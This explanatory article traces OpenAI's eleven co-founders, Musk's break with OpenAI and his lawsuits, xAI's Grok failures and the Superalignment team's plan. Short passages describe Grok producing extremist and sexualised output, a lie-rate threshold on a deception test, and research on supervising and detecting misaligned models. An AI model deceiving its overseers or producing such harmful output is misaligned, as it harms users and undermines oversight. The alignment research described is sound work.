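# OpenAI's co-founders: their roles, departures and later views on AI risk

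## The founding team of December 2015 and who counts as a co-founder

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with eleven leaders and founding members and $1 billion in pledges. In 2019 the nonprofit created a capped-profit subsidiary, which could take investors' money and give staff equity but limited investors' returns. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation at the same time, and it appoints the corporation's board.

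Most of the eleven have since left, some to join or start competitors, and they have disagreed publicly about how dangerous AI is. A few terms recur in their statements. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though speakers define it differently. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

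### Talks, a dinner and the job offers

Elon Musk and Sam Altman, two of the eleven, had the idea for OpenAI and the connections to start it. Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches startups. By early 2015 both had publicly called advanced AI a threat to human survival.

In emails with Musk in May and June 2015, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI inside Y Combinator, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI*, a chronology that summarises the founders' correspondence. The premise was that somebody would build general AI whatever they did, so it had better be people who put safety first. A nonprofit foundation would own the technology, and Altman suggested Musk, Bill Gates and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar as the kind of people to govern it. A small group of top researchers would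 do the work for competitive pay. They would decide later whether to publish the results as open source. Musk agreed with the plan and stressed governance and safety.

In May 2015, Greg Brockman resigned as chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, saying he hadn't decided what to build next. Around July, Altman set up a dinner in Menlo Park, California, to talk about starting an AI research organisation. The guests included Brockman, Musk, Ilya Sutskever, who was then a researcher at Google, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano. The last three were not on the founding list five months later. Amodei and Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Brockman told Business Insider, in *We talked to the tech chief of Elon Musk's new company*, that OpenAI grew out of "a bunch of conversations" among himself, Musk, Altman and others. His account fits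 the emails better than any story with a single founding moment.

Brockman then did much of the recruiting. He met Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, and drew up a list of leading researchers to approach. Several of the candidates discussed AGI at a gathering in Napa, California. Wojciech Zaremba, then finishing a doctorate at New York University, met Altman, Sutskever, John Schulman and Andrej Karpathy there. These details come from the Observer's *Only 4 of OpenAI’s 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024). Nine people from Brockman's list said yes and became the first employees.

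In late November, the plan was still a Y Combinator project with the working name YC AI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that Brockman sent the first batch of formal job offers under that name. That same week, Altman and Musk were working out the structure, a Delaware nonprofit whose board would include the two of them and Sutskever, with two outsiders to be added later. Altman wanted a bylaw requiring the board's approval before the organisation released any technology that could endanger humanity. The laboratory became independent of Y Combinator, as Musk wanted.

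Musk also increased the planned funding. Altman and Brockman had meant to raise $100 million, but Musk argued for a public commitment of $1 billion so that researchers would believe OpenAI could compete with Google. He offered to cover whatever the other donors did not.

Some rival companies made last-minute offers to the recruits at an AI conference held in the week of the launch, and the sums were large enough that Musk and Altman delayed the announcement. Zaremba turned down money that he described to Wired in 2016 as "borderline crazy", two to three times what he took to be his market value. On the day of the launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was preparing huge counteroffers to the whole staff. According to Timelines Wiki's summary of the exchange, Altman's answer was to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and Musk offered to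 contact people personally. The recruits did give up money to join, as is usually said, but Altman was relying on pay as well as the mission to keep them.

### What the announcement promised

Brockman and Sutskever announced OpenAI in a short post on 11 December 2015 (OpenAI, 2015). They described a nonprofit that would advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Staff would publish papers and code, and the laboratory would share any patents with the world.

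The post names Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as CTO. It lists seven "other founding members": Wojciech Zaremba, John Schulman, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung and Pamela Vagata. It gives them no individual roles and describes them collectively as "world-class research engineers and scientists". It also names five advisers: Yoshua Bengio, Pieter Abbeel, Alan Kay, Sergey Levine and Vishal Sikka.

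Brockman and Sutskever's post discussed the stakes briefly and even-handedly. They wrote that AI systems in 2015 were narrow but might, in the extreme case, reach human performance on "virtually every intellectual task", which is close to what people now call AGI. They found it hard to fathom how much such a system could help society, and equally hard to imagine the damage if people built or used it "incorrectly". That wording covers both a system its makers fail to control and one that works perfectly for somebody with bad aims. Since nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, they wanted a leading laboratory in place that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. The post doesn't mention extinction or alignment, even though both co-chairs had already spoken of threats to humanity's existence.

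Part of the reason may be that the text was a recruiting document. Three days before the launch, Musk told the others that the opening summary mattered for attracting top talent and that everyone would quote it, and Altman revised the draft with that in mind. The wording is better evidence of what the founders wanted researchers to hear than of how worried each of them was.

In the copy of the press release that Conn (2015) published the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends "as possible". It is unclear who cut the qualifier, or when. The founders of 2015 did accept that safety could justify keeping some work private. An early version of OpenAI's website raised the possibility of "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". In March 2016, Brockman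 cleared a similar answer with Musk before giving it to Wired.

OpenAI's donors were Altman, Brockman, Musk, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian IT company Infosys, and YC Research, Y Combinator's nonprofit research arm. Together they "committed" $1 billion, with no breakdown by donor and no timetable, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. On the day of the launch, Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, wrote of "the $1 billion donated", but OpenAI never received the full amount. Its tax filings show about $133 million received by 2021, roughly 13 percent of the commitment.

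That was not obviously a broken promise, since nobody had named a date. But OpenAI would have had less reason to open itself to investors in 2019 if it had really had $1 billion. Musk, who had offered to make up any shortfall, had left the board in 2018 after a dispute over control.

Higginbotham also complained that a project claiming to act for all of humanity lacked people from Washington and activists for communities that biased software had already harmed. Apart from the two co-chairs, the launch team consisted entirely of engineers and researchers, which supports her complaint.

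### Donors, dinner guests and founders

The word "co-founder" does not occur in the announcement. The usual total of eleven comes from adding its seven "founding members", Brockman and Sutskever, and the two co-chairs, as the technology writer Siegler does. Journalists have mostly adopted this total. Silicon Republic, for instance, called Schulman one of 11 co-founders when he left for Anthropic in 2024.

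Accounts of who founded OpenAI differed from the start. Three days after the launch, Fortune (2015) wrote of the entrepreneurs and scientists "who've started OpenAI" and named two of the entrepreneurs, Musk and Reid Hoffman. The announcement lists Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, only as a donor.

Jessica Livingston's case is similar. Livingston co-founded Y Combinator and wrote *Founders at Work*, a 2007 book of interviews with people who started companies. Timelines Wiki's summary of 2015 says she joined Altman, Brockman, Hoffman, Thiel, Musk and others to "establish" OpenAI. The names it gives are the announcement's list of donors, which includes Amazon Web Services and Infosys, so counting Livingston as a co-founder on this basis would mean counting those companies too. The wiki is also inconsistent, since its overview of the period credits the founding to Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever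 "and others". It quotes nothing from Livingston about her role.

Sources closer to the two donors, Livingston and Hoffman, give them a smaller role. OpenAI's early website listed both under "Sponsors", alongside Altman, Brockman, Musk and Thiel. An older version of Wikipedia's article on Jessica Livingston calls her one of OpenAI's financial backers.

Livingston's role at Y Combinator is a better argument for counting her as a co-founder of OpenAI than her donation, although it is circumstantial. Y Combinator was heavily involved in the early project. Altman was its president, Blackwell was another of its founders, its research arm gave money, and the first job offers carried its name. Livingston also has a history of getting too little credit. A month before OpenAI's launch, her husband, Graham (2015), complained in *Jessica Livingston* that an article had called Y Combinator's early days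 a "one-man show" when much of what was most novel about the firm was her doing. Still, a large role in Y Combinator doesn't establish a role in OpenAI, and her documented tie to the laboratory is a donation.

No single definition of a founder fits exactly the eleven people on the list. Counting everyone who was present when the idea took shape could add the guests at Altman's dinner, including Amodei, Olah and Christiano. Requiring work at the laboratory from its first day could exclude the co-chairs, since Altman was still running Y Combinator and Musk was running two large companies. It could also exclude Sutskever, who, according to Timelines Wiki, joined as research director only in January 2016. The list is best understood as the group that OpenAI chose to present on one particular day. It is a little arbitrary, but it is a dated public record that nobody could change later to suit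 a career or a lawsuit.

### Blackwell, Cheung and Vagata

Three of the eleven co-founders left early and have had little public part in OpenAI's later disputes. Most of the details below about their careers come from *Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company*, and the jobs listed are those they held in July 2024.

Trevor Blackwell, a Canadian programmer and roboticist, was a founding researcher at OpenAI and worked there until 2017. He met Altman at Y Combinator, where he was a partner until 2020. Livingston and Graham had recruited him and Robert Morris the day after deciding to start the firm, and the two recruits read applications and interviewed founders while the couple ran it. Blackwell also led a robotics company, Anybots, from 2001 to 2012. In 2007 he built what the Observer's survey calls the first two-legged robot to balance dynamically, by constantly correcting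 its own movement.

Vicki Cheung was one of the first engineers at the language-learning company Duolingo and then spent a year at TrueVault. She contacted OpenAI while it was still secret, and there was no real interview process. In a 2021 podcast she recalled that at first it was "just me and Greg Brockman working in his apartment". She was head of infrastructure for two years, running the computing systems the researchers depended on. She left in 2018 for a software job at the ride-hailing company Lyft. In 2020 she co-founded Gantry with Josh Tobin, another early OpenAI employee, and was its chief technology officer. Gantry makes tools that companies use to check how well their machine-learning models perform.

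Pamela Vagata had the shortest stay. She began at Microsoft and then spent six years at Facebook, two of them as an AI research engineer. Her role at OpenAI is uncertain. According to a biography at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, she played a crucial part in OpenAI's foundational infrastructure and early products. But she was there for about a year at most, since by the end of 2016 she had moved to Stripe as one of its technical leads for AI. OpenAI's main releases in that time were Gym and Universe, two free toolkits for researchers. In 2021 she founded Pebblebed, a venture capital firm that invests in young AI companies.

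The survey contains no statement by any of the three about the dangers of AI. The closest is the launch post, which Conn's copy attributes to Brockman, Sutskever "and the OpenAI team". Belonging to a team in 2015 is very weak evidence of what someone thinks a decade later, so their views are best left as unknown.

### Two public statements from 2023

In the spring of 2023, people from across the field signed two public statements on the dangers of AI, which appeared within about two months of each other. The signatures are public, so readers can roughly compare the views of all the co-founders by checking who signed each statement.

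In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, hosted an open letter. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed, of whom Musk was the most prominent. No OpenAI employee had signed by 28 March. Altman's name appeared on the list and then disappeared. This may have been a prank, since Perrigo's magazine, TIME, could not confirm that all the signatures were genuine.

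The second statement, in May, was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. The signatories hold that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, which makes this list the more reliable of the two. The version of the *Statement on AI Risk* that the Center displayed in 2024 lists four of the eleven: Altman, Sutskever, Schulman and Zaremba.

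| Founder | Post in the 2015 announcement | March 2023 pause letter | May 2023 extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Co-chair | Name appeared, then vanished | Signed |
| Elon Musk | Co-chair | Signed | Not listed |
| Ilya Sutskever | Research director | Not signed by 28 March | Signed |
| Greg Brockman | CTO | Not signed by 28 March | Not listed |
| John Schulman | Founding member | Not signed by 28 March | Signed |
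| Wojciech Zaremba | Founding member | Not signed by 28 March | Signed |
| Andrej Karpathy | Founding member | Not signed by 28 March | Not listed |
| Durk Kingma | Founding member | Not known | Not listed |
| Trevor Blackwell | Founding member | Not known | Not listed |
| Vicki Cheung | Founding member | Not known | Not listed |
| Pamela Vagata | Founding member | Not known | Not listed |

All four who signed in May worked at OpenAI at the time. The March letter would have stopped their own work for half a year, while the May sentence committed nobody to anything in particular. Altman had faulted the letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Fortune (2023) pointed out that the 22-word May sentence hardly had more. A signature in May is good evidence that the signer was willing to publicly call extinction a serious possibility, but not evidence of whether they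 would slow down.

Missing names are harder to interpret. People may not sign because nobody asked them, or because they dislike joint statements or some of the other signatories. Brockman isn't on the May list, although Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, and many of its researchers are. His absence isn't clear evidence of dissent, since Musk isn't on the list either, and he had just signed a much harsher letter. Two co-founders of Musk's own AI company, xAI, did sign in May. For Brockman, Musk and Karpathy, later speeches and interviews provide other evidence of their views.

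## Elon Musk: co-chair, departure, lawsuits and xAI

Elon Musk was the most famous of the eleven and, for the first two years, OpenAI's largest source of cash. He gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A March blog post by OpenAI (2024) put his contribution at less than $45 million and everyone else's at more than $90 million. That makes his share a third at most, but most of the other money came later. According to Brockman's notes of a November 2017 conversation, Musk complained that he hadn't expected to supply 70 percent of the cash and that people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing. OpenAI relied heavily on his money then, so the others had to take his threat to stop paying seriously.

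As co-chair, Musk mostly pushed OpenAI to move quickly and recruit talented people. In February 2016 he told Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that OpenAI needed a significant result within six to nine months, so that the best researchers would notice it. He also guarded its independence. That September, Microsoft offered OpenAI computing time on terms that included promoting Microsoft's cloud service. Musk wrote that this made him "feel nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the condition. OpenAI says he was less careful about its independence from his own companies. It says that he asked for help with Tesla's self-driving software in early 2017, that several researchers spent significant time on it, and that he then hired one of them, Karpathy.

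Nearly all the evidence about Musk's break with OpenAI comes from documents that he or OpenAI chose to release. Musk's lawyers filed emails as court exhibits in 2024 and later quoted from Brockman's private journal. OpenAI posted selected emails in March and December 2024, and longer passages of the journal in January 2026.

### The 2017 talks about a for-profit

The trouble began with OpenAI's need for more computing power. OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2, and in June 2017 Sutskever wrote that the laboratory needed ten times as many GPUs, the chips used to train AI, within a month or two. Musk replied that they should find the cheapest way to make sure computing power was "not a constraint". In July, Sutskever estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware, an optimistic figure that was still far more than anyone was donating.

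OpenAI (2024) released these messages that December to show that Musk had agreed to a for-profit, and the evidence that he did is strong. After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be now. A week later, Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans and called it "another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a sequence: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date. When OpenAI's system beat top Dota players on 11 August, Musk called it "the triggering event" for the next step.

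The co-founders could not agree on who would be in charge. In a 28 August email that became a court exhibit, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever could accept his having near full control for two or three years if he put in the hours. Their one fixed condition was an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied seven minutes later: "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company."

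Musk wanted between 50 and 60 percent of the shares, according to Zilis's texts to Brockman, and OpenAI says he also insisted on being chief executive. On 13 September he proposed a board on which he would appoint four members, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats elected by ordinary shareholders. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that "this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 or 16 people, and with 16 he would control a quarter of the votes. OpenAI's summary quotes only the first half of his sentence about control, though OpenAI includes the full email below it. On 15 September, Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies to house the new venture.

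Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been wrong not to raise their worries sooner. They said the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it mattered to him very much. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the role. They also didn't think they could rely on being free to leave, because once the company was close to AGI it would matter more than any individual. They pointed out that Musk himself feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that it made no sense to respond by setting up a company in which Musk could do the same.

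This is a serious safety argument even if Musk had good intentions, because it concerns what an owner could do after changing his mind. The two authors also applied it to Altman, which Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* described as the more surprising part. They wrote that they could not fully trust Altman's judgement, did not understand why he wanted the chief executive's title, and wondered whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation". They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns within two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control.

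Musk replied nine minutes later, according to the timestamps. He wrote that he had "had enough" and that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would give no more money until they committed to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who funded their startup for free. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

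Zilis then told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman, found their messages "childish at times", and wanted ten days away to decide how much to work with them. Her email is in the court exhibits but not in OpenAI's December selection, where the episode ends with Altman's enthusiasm. The court's and OpenAI's copies of the 20 September email also differ in a phrase about an agreement not to poach staff, so at least one of them isn't an exact transcript.

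### Brockman's journal

Over the following weeks, Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he wanted two more board seats, a promise that they would not quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit OpenAI's staff. They never accepted. Brockman's journal entries from early November show them trying to decide, and both sides have used these entries as evidence.

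Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman as writing that the two "truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation, and that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". The lawyers also quoted his line that if they converted three months later, "then it was a lie", and argued that the founders were hiding a plan from their main donor. OpenAI published the surrounding text, in which Brockman suggests saying instead that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising looked. OpenAI says they avoided the lie by refusing to promise. It also published notes of a September call in which Musk discussed moving from a nonprofit to a "B-corp or C-corp". His lawyers had quoted only his wish that OpenAI stay an "essentially philanthropic endeavor".

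The added context weakens Musk's argument that he wanted only a nonprofit. It doesn't clear Brockman, who also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". Brockman expected that Musk could correctly say they hadn't been honest with him if they became a for-profit without him, and thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. OpenAI concedes that the founders considered removing Musk from the board but says they decided it would be wrong.

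OpenAI also quoted the journal selectively. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI's rebuttal did not address an entry in which Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what would take me to $1B?" That question is awkward for an organisation that had promised to work free of financial pressure. But it is a private question rather than a decision, and only someone who has read the whole journal could judge how far money influenced him.

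### Tesla and the resignation

After the for-profit talks failed, Musk argued that OpenAI should join Tesla. OpenAI says he offered a budget of $1 billion that would rise steeply, but that its team did not want to work for a carmaker. In January 2018, the founders considered raising money by selling a new cryptocurrency. Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about the plan, and by the end of the month Musk had turned against it.

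On 31 January Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy, by then at Tesla, argued in more detail for merging OpenAI with Tesla. He thought OpenAI was burning cash and could never match Google's spending, and that by continuing to publish its research it might even be helping Google for free. Tesla could serve as its "cash cow", with revenue from self-driving cars paying for the research. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman and called Tesla the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", though he thought the chance of success was small even then.

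Brockman argued that OpenAI should expand instead and try to remain a nonprofit, because he considered its "moral high ground" its biggest asset. He wanted more work on safety, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." In the same email, he judged that OpenAI was on course to solve safety within three years, at least in broad strokes.

Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February 2018. The public explanation was a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work. The conflict was real, since he told the staff he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, but the emails show that he left after losing an argument about control and money. In late March, Zilis reminded him that he was still technically a director and should send a one-line resignation backdated to February.

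Musk stayed in touch with OpenAI. Zilis told him in March 2018 that Altman was working on an investment with a capped return, and a year later OpenAI sent him its announcement of the capped-profit company in advance. He asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the company. In December 2018 he had written that, without dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google was "0%. Not 1%." He was wrong about that, but he also wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately", and its leaders later gave similar reasoning for taking investors' money.

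By October 2022 Musk had changed his tone. After reading that investors might value OpenAI at $20 billion, he texted Altman that he had provided almost all its early funding and that this was "a bait and switch". Altman replied that OpenAI had offered Musk equity in 2019, which Musk had declined, and that the offer still stood.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in a San Francisco state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew that case before a hearing, changed lawyers and filed again in federal court in August. He added Microsoft as a defendant in the new suit, which eventually grew to 26 claims, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Judge’s ruling gives Musk green light to press forward*. OpenAI countersued in April 2025, accusing him of harassment and of making a "sham bid" for its assets. The judge let the counterclaims proceed, according to Arab News' *Musk’s bid to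 dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court*.

Musk argued that he had given money to a charity whose leaders then turned it into a business and enriched themselves. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations came with no conditions, that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google, and that Musk was trying to slow down a rival of his own AI company. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear but refused to throw out the charitable-trust claim.

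Musk dropped his fraud claims on the eve of trial, leaving two of the 26 claims, Fortune (2026) reported. He sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, not for himself, and asked the court to remove Altman from the board. Giving up the money weakens the theory that he sued to get rich, but not the theory that he sued to hurt a competitor, because a payment that large would have badly damaged OpenAI's business.

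The trial opened in Oakland in late April, and Musk testified for three days. He told the court that OpenAI's leaders had duped him. He also warned that AI could kill everyone, until the judge cut him off. When his lawyer asked what Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI, could discuss on the stand, the judge ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. As a result, three weeks of testimony revealed little about whether either company was safe.

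Some of the testimony was relevant to motives. Asked under cross-examination whether xAI had trained its chatbot Grok on the outputs of OpenAI's models, Musk said "Partly" and called it a general practice in the industry. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk had never complained to him that the company's investments broke any commitment. On the last day, the judge called the entire trial "a giant irony" as the lawyers argued over whose statements were accurate.

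On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their role was only advisory, but the judge immediately adopted their finding and dismissed the claims. Fortune (2026) reported that the limit was three years. Musk filed the federal suit in August 2024, so the cutoff was August 2021. He had known about the capped-profit company since before its launch in 2019, which helps explain why the old emails mattered so much.

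The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. The Decoder (2026) examined the verdict form and found that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Both sides have since obscured this by making claims the jury never ruled on. Musk wrote that nobody following the case doubted that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" An undated OpenAI page calls his suits baseless and says the jury found against him after "carefully weighing all the evidence". In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi, who often doubts Altman's candour, still considers Altman's account of the 2018 split more accurate than Musk's, and the emails support this view.

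Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear how far that appeal has gone. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because timing is a question of fact and there was substantial evidence for the jury's answer, DW reported. In July 2026 she issued an order in the same case that could let Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft go forward, although she was sceptical of them, according to Swift and Wilts (2026) in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*.

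Musk's company xAI has two other cases against OpenAI. One accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. A judge dismissed it in June 2026, and xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The other, in Texas, challenges the deal that put ChatGPT on the iPhone. xAI settled with Apple in September but is still pursuing its claims against OpenAI.

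### Warnings since 2014

Musk was warning about AI before OpenAI was founded. In August 2014 he tweeted that it was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that October he said at MIT that building it was like "summoning the demon". He has said that OpenAI was founded because Larry Page, the co-founder of Google and once a close friend, did not take AI safety seriously enough. In July 2017, two days after he and Brockman discussed giving up OpenAI's nonprofit structure, he told American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that they should regulate it before something went wrong.

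In his private emails from those years, though, Musk wrote far more about losing to Google than about how anyone would make a powerful system safe. The two concerns are compatible, since he thought Google would be careless. But the remedy he proposed was nearly always a stronger competitor, preferably one he controlled.

In March 2024 Musk said he probably agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 percent. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that it was 20 percent. He gave no model or time limit for either figure, so they are best read as a sign of how seriously he takes the risk. He has also sometimes supported rules that would bind his own company. In August 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California safety bill that OpenAI opposed, and in September 2026 he backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown.

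### xAI and Grok

Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the letter asking laboratories to pause. He also confirmed that he was planning an alternative to ChatGPT, which Victor and McLaughlin described as "anti-woke" in *OpenAI President on Musk Criticism*. Brockman told them that ChatGPT's critics had a point and that OpenAI had been too slow to let users adjust the chatbot's behaviour.

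When Musk presented xAI publicly in July 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but didn't think that was realistic. Altman had given almost the same reason for starting OpenAI eight years earlier. Musk's new argument was that a "maximally curious", truth-seeking AI would want to keep humanity around, because a world with people is more interesting than one without them.

Curiosity is a weak basis for safety. Scientists find mice interesting but often harm them in experiments. Even if a curious AI preserved humanity, it might not leave people free or happy, and the argument includes no method for training an AI to be curious in the intended way. It does address a real problem, since an AI trained to give approved answers may learn to deceive.

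xAI took over X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. By September, Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* was calling the business SpaceXAI. Musk had objected in 2018 that OpenAI could not survive without a richer company behind it, and his own laboratory now has one.

xAI was late to publish safety policies. Its February 2025 draft applied only to unspecified future models, and the company then missed its own deadline for a final version. The final framework, published in August 2025, set limits for releasing a model. One was a lie rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own apparent beliefs under pressure. That is a low bar for a company founded on truth-seeking. The framework also set a stricter limit on answers that could help with biological weapons.

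In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and published those instructions in response. In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior" and said that an update, live for 16 hours, had made the chatbot imitate extremist posts on X. The day after the incident, xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised. xAI published a report in August.

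Around the start of 2026, Grok's image tool produced sexualised pictures of real people, including some minors, at users' request. Regulators in several countries opened investigations. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and the company restricted the editing of pictures of real people.

These failures matter because xAI repeatedly released changes without catching behaviour that ordinary testing should have found. None came close to the catastrophe Musk warns about, and other laboratories have had embarrassing failures too, but a developer who puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent has more reason than most to test before release. xAI has also resisted outside scrutiny. It is fighting a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data, arguing that the law would expose trade secrets. A district court refused to block the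 law, and in July 2026 the state asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

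## Sutskever, Schulman, Kingma and Karpathy: the researchers who left

Four of the launch team's best-known researchers have also left OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever started his own laboratory, while John Schulman, Durk Kingma and Andrej Karpathy have each joined Anthropic at some point. When they left, none of the four said it was because OpenAI neglected safety, and Schulman explicitly denied that this was his reason. People still often cite the departures as evidence of such neglect.

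### Sutskever and the Superalignment team

Sutskever was a leading researcher before OpenAI existed. In 2012 he, Alex Krizhevsky and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, an image-recognition system whose success persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning. At OpenAI he was research director, then chief scientist, and he sat on the board. He was the main advocate of scaling, the belief that a fairly simple network becomes far more capable if you train it with more data and computing power. OpenAI used this approach to build the GPT models behind ChatGPT.

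In July 2023, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's alignment work, announced a Superalignment team and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. They wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, that it could lead to human extinction, and that nobody yet had a way to control it. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

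Developers align chatbots by having people judge the answers, but people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. To address this, Sutskever and Leike planned to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use a great deal of computing power to let it work on aligning stronger systems. To check the automated researcher, they would have other AI systems help people evaluate its work, examine its internal workings, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests detected them. The plan's weakness is that the first automated researcher must already be trustworthy, or it could pass its faults on to its successors.

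The team published an experiment on this problem in December 2023, with Sutskever as a co-author. They used a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, as a stand-in for the human supervisor, and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on its often mistaken labels. When they used a technique that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers, it performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This showed that a strong model can do better than its weak supervisor, though GPT-4 still fell well short of its full ability. The researchers warned that a future model might imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated the small model's.

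OpenAI apparently never delivered the promised computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to providing 20 percent. By then Sutskever and Leike had both resigned, and OpenAI had dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year project.

### The removal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 Sutskever helped remove Altman as chief executive. The most detailed account of his part is his deposition of 1 October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had been waiting for a board without a majority friendly to Altman. Three directors resigned during 2023, leaving Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The bylaws let a majority remove any director without warning,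 so Sutskever and the outsiders had the four votes they needed.

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request, which he began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a self-deleting email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the problems disappear. Most of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of her claims with the people involved. He testified that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in cases like this. In April 2026 the New Yorker described a file of about 70 pages that he and others had compiled, so the memo may have been only part of what the directors saw.

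The board dismissed Altman by video call on 17 November. The directors said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with them and that they had lost confidence in him, but they gave no examples. Sutskever told the staff that the board was doing its duty. He testified that he hadn't expected the staff to cheer or to feel strongly either way.

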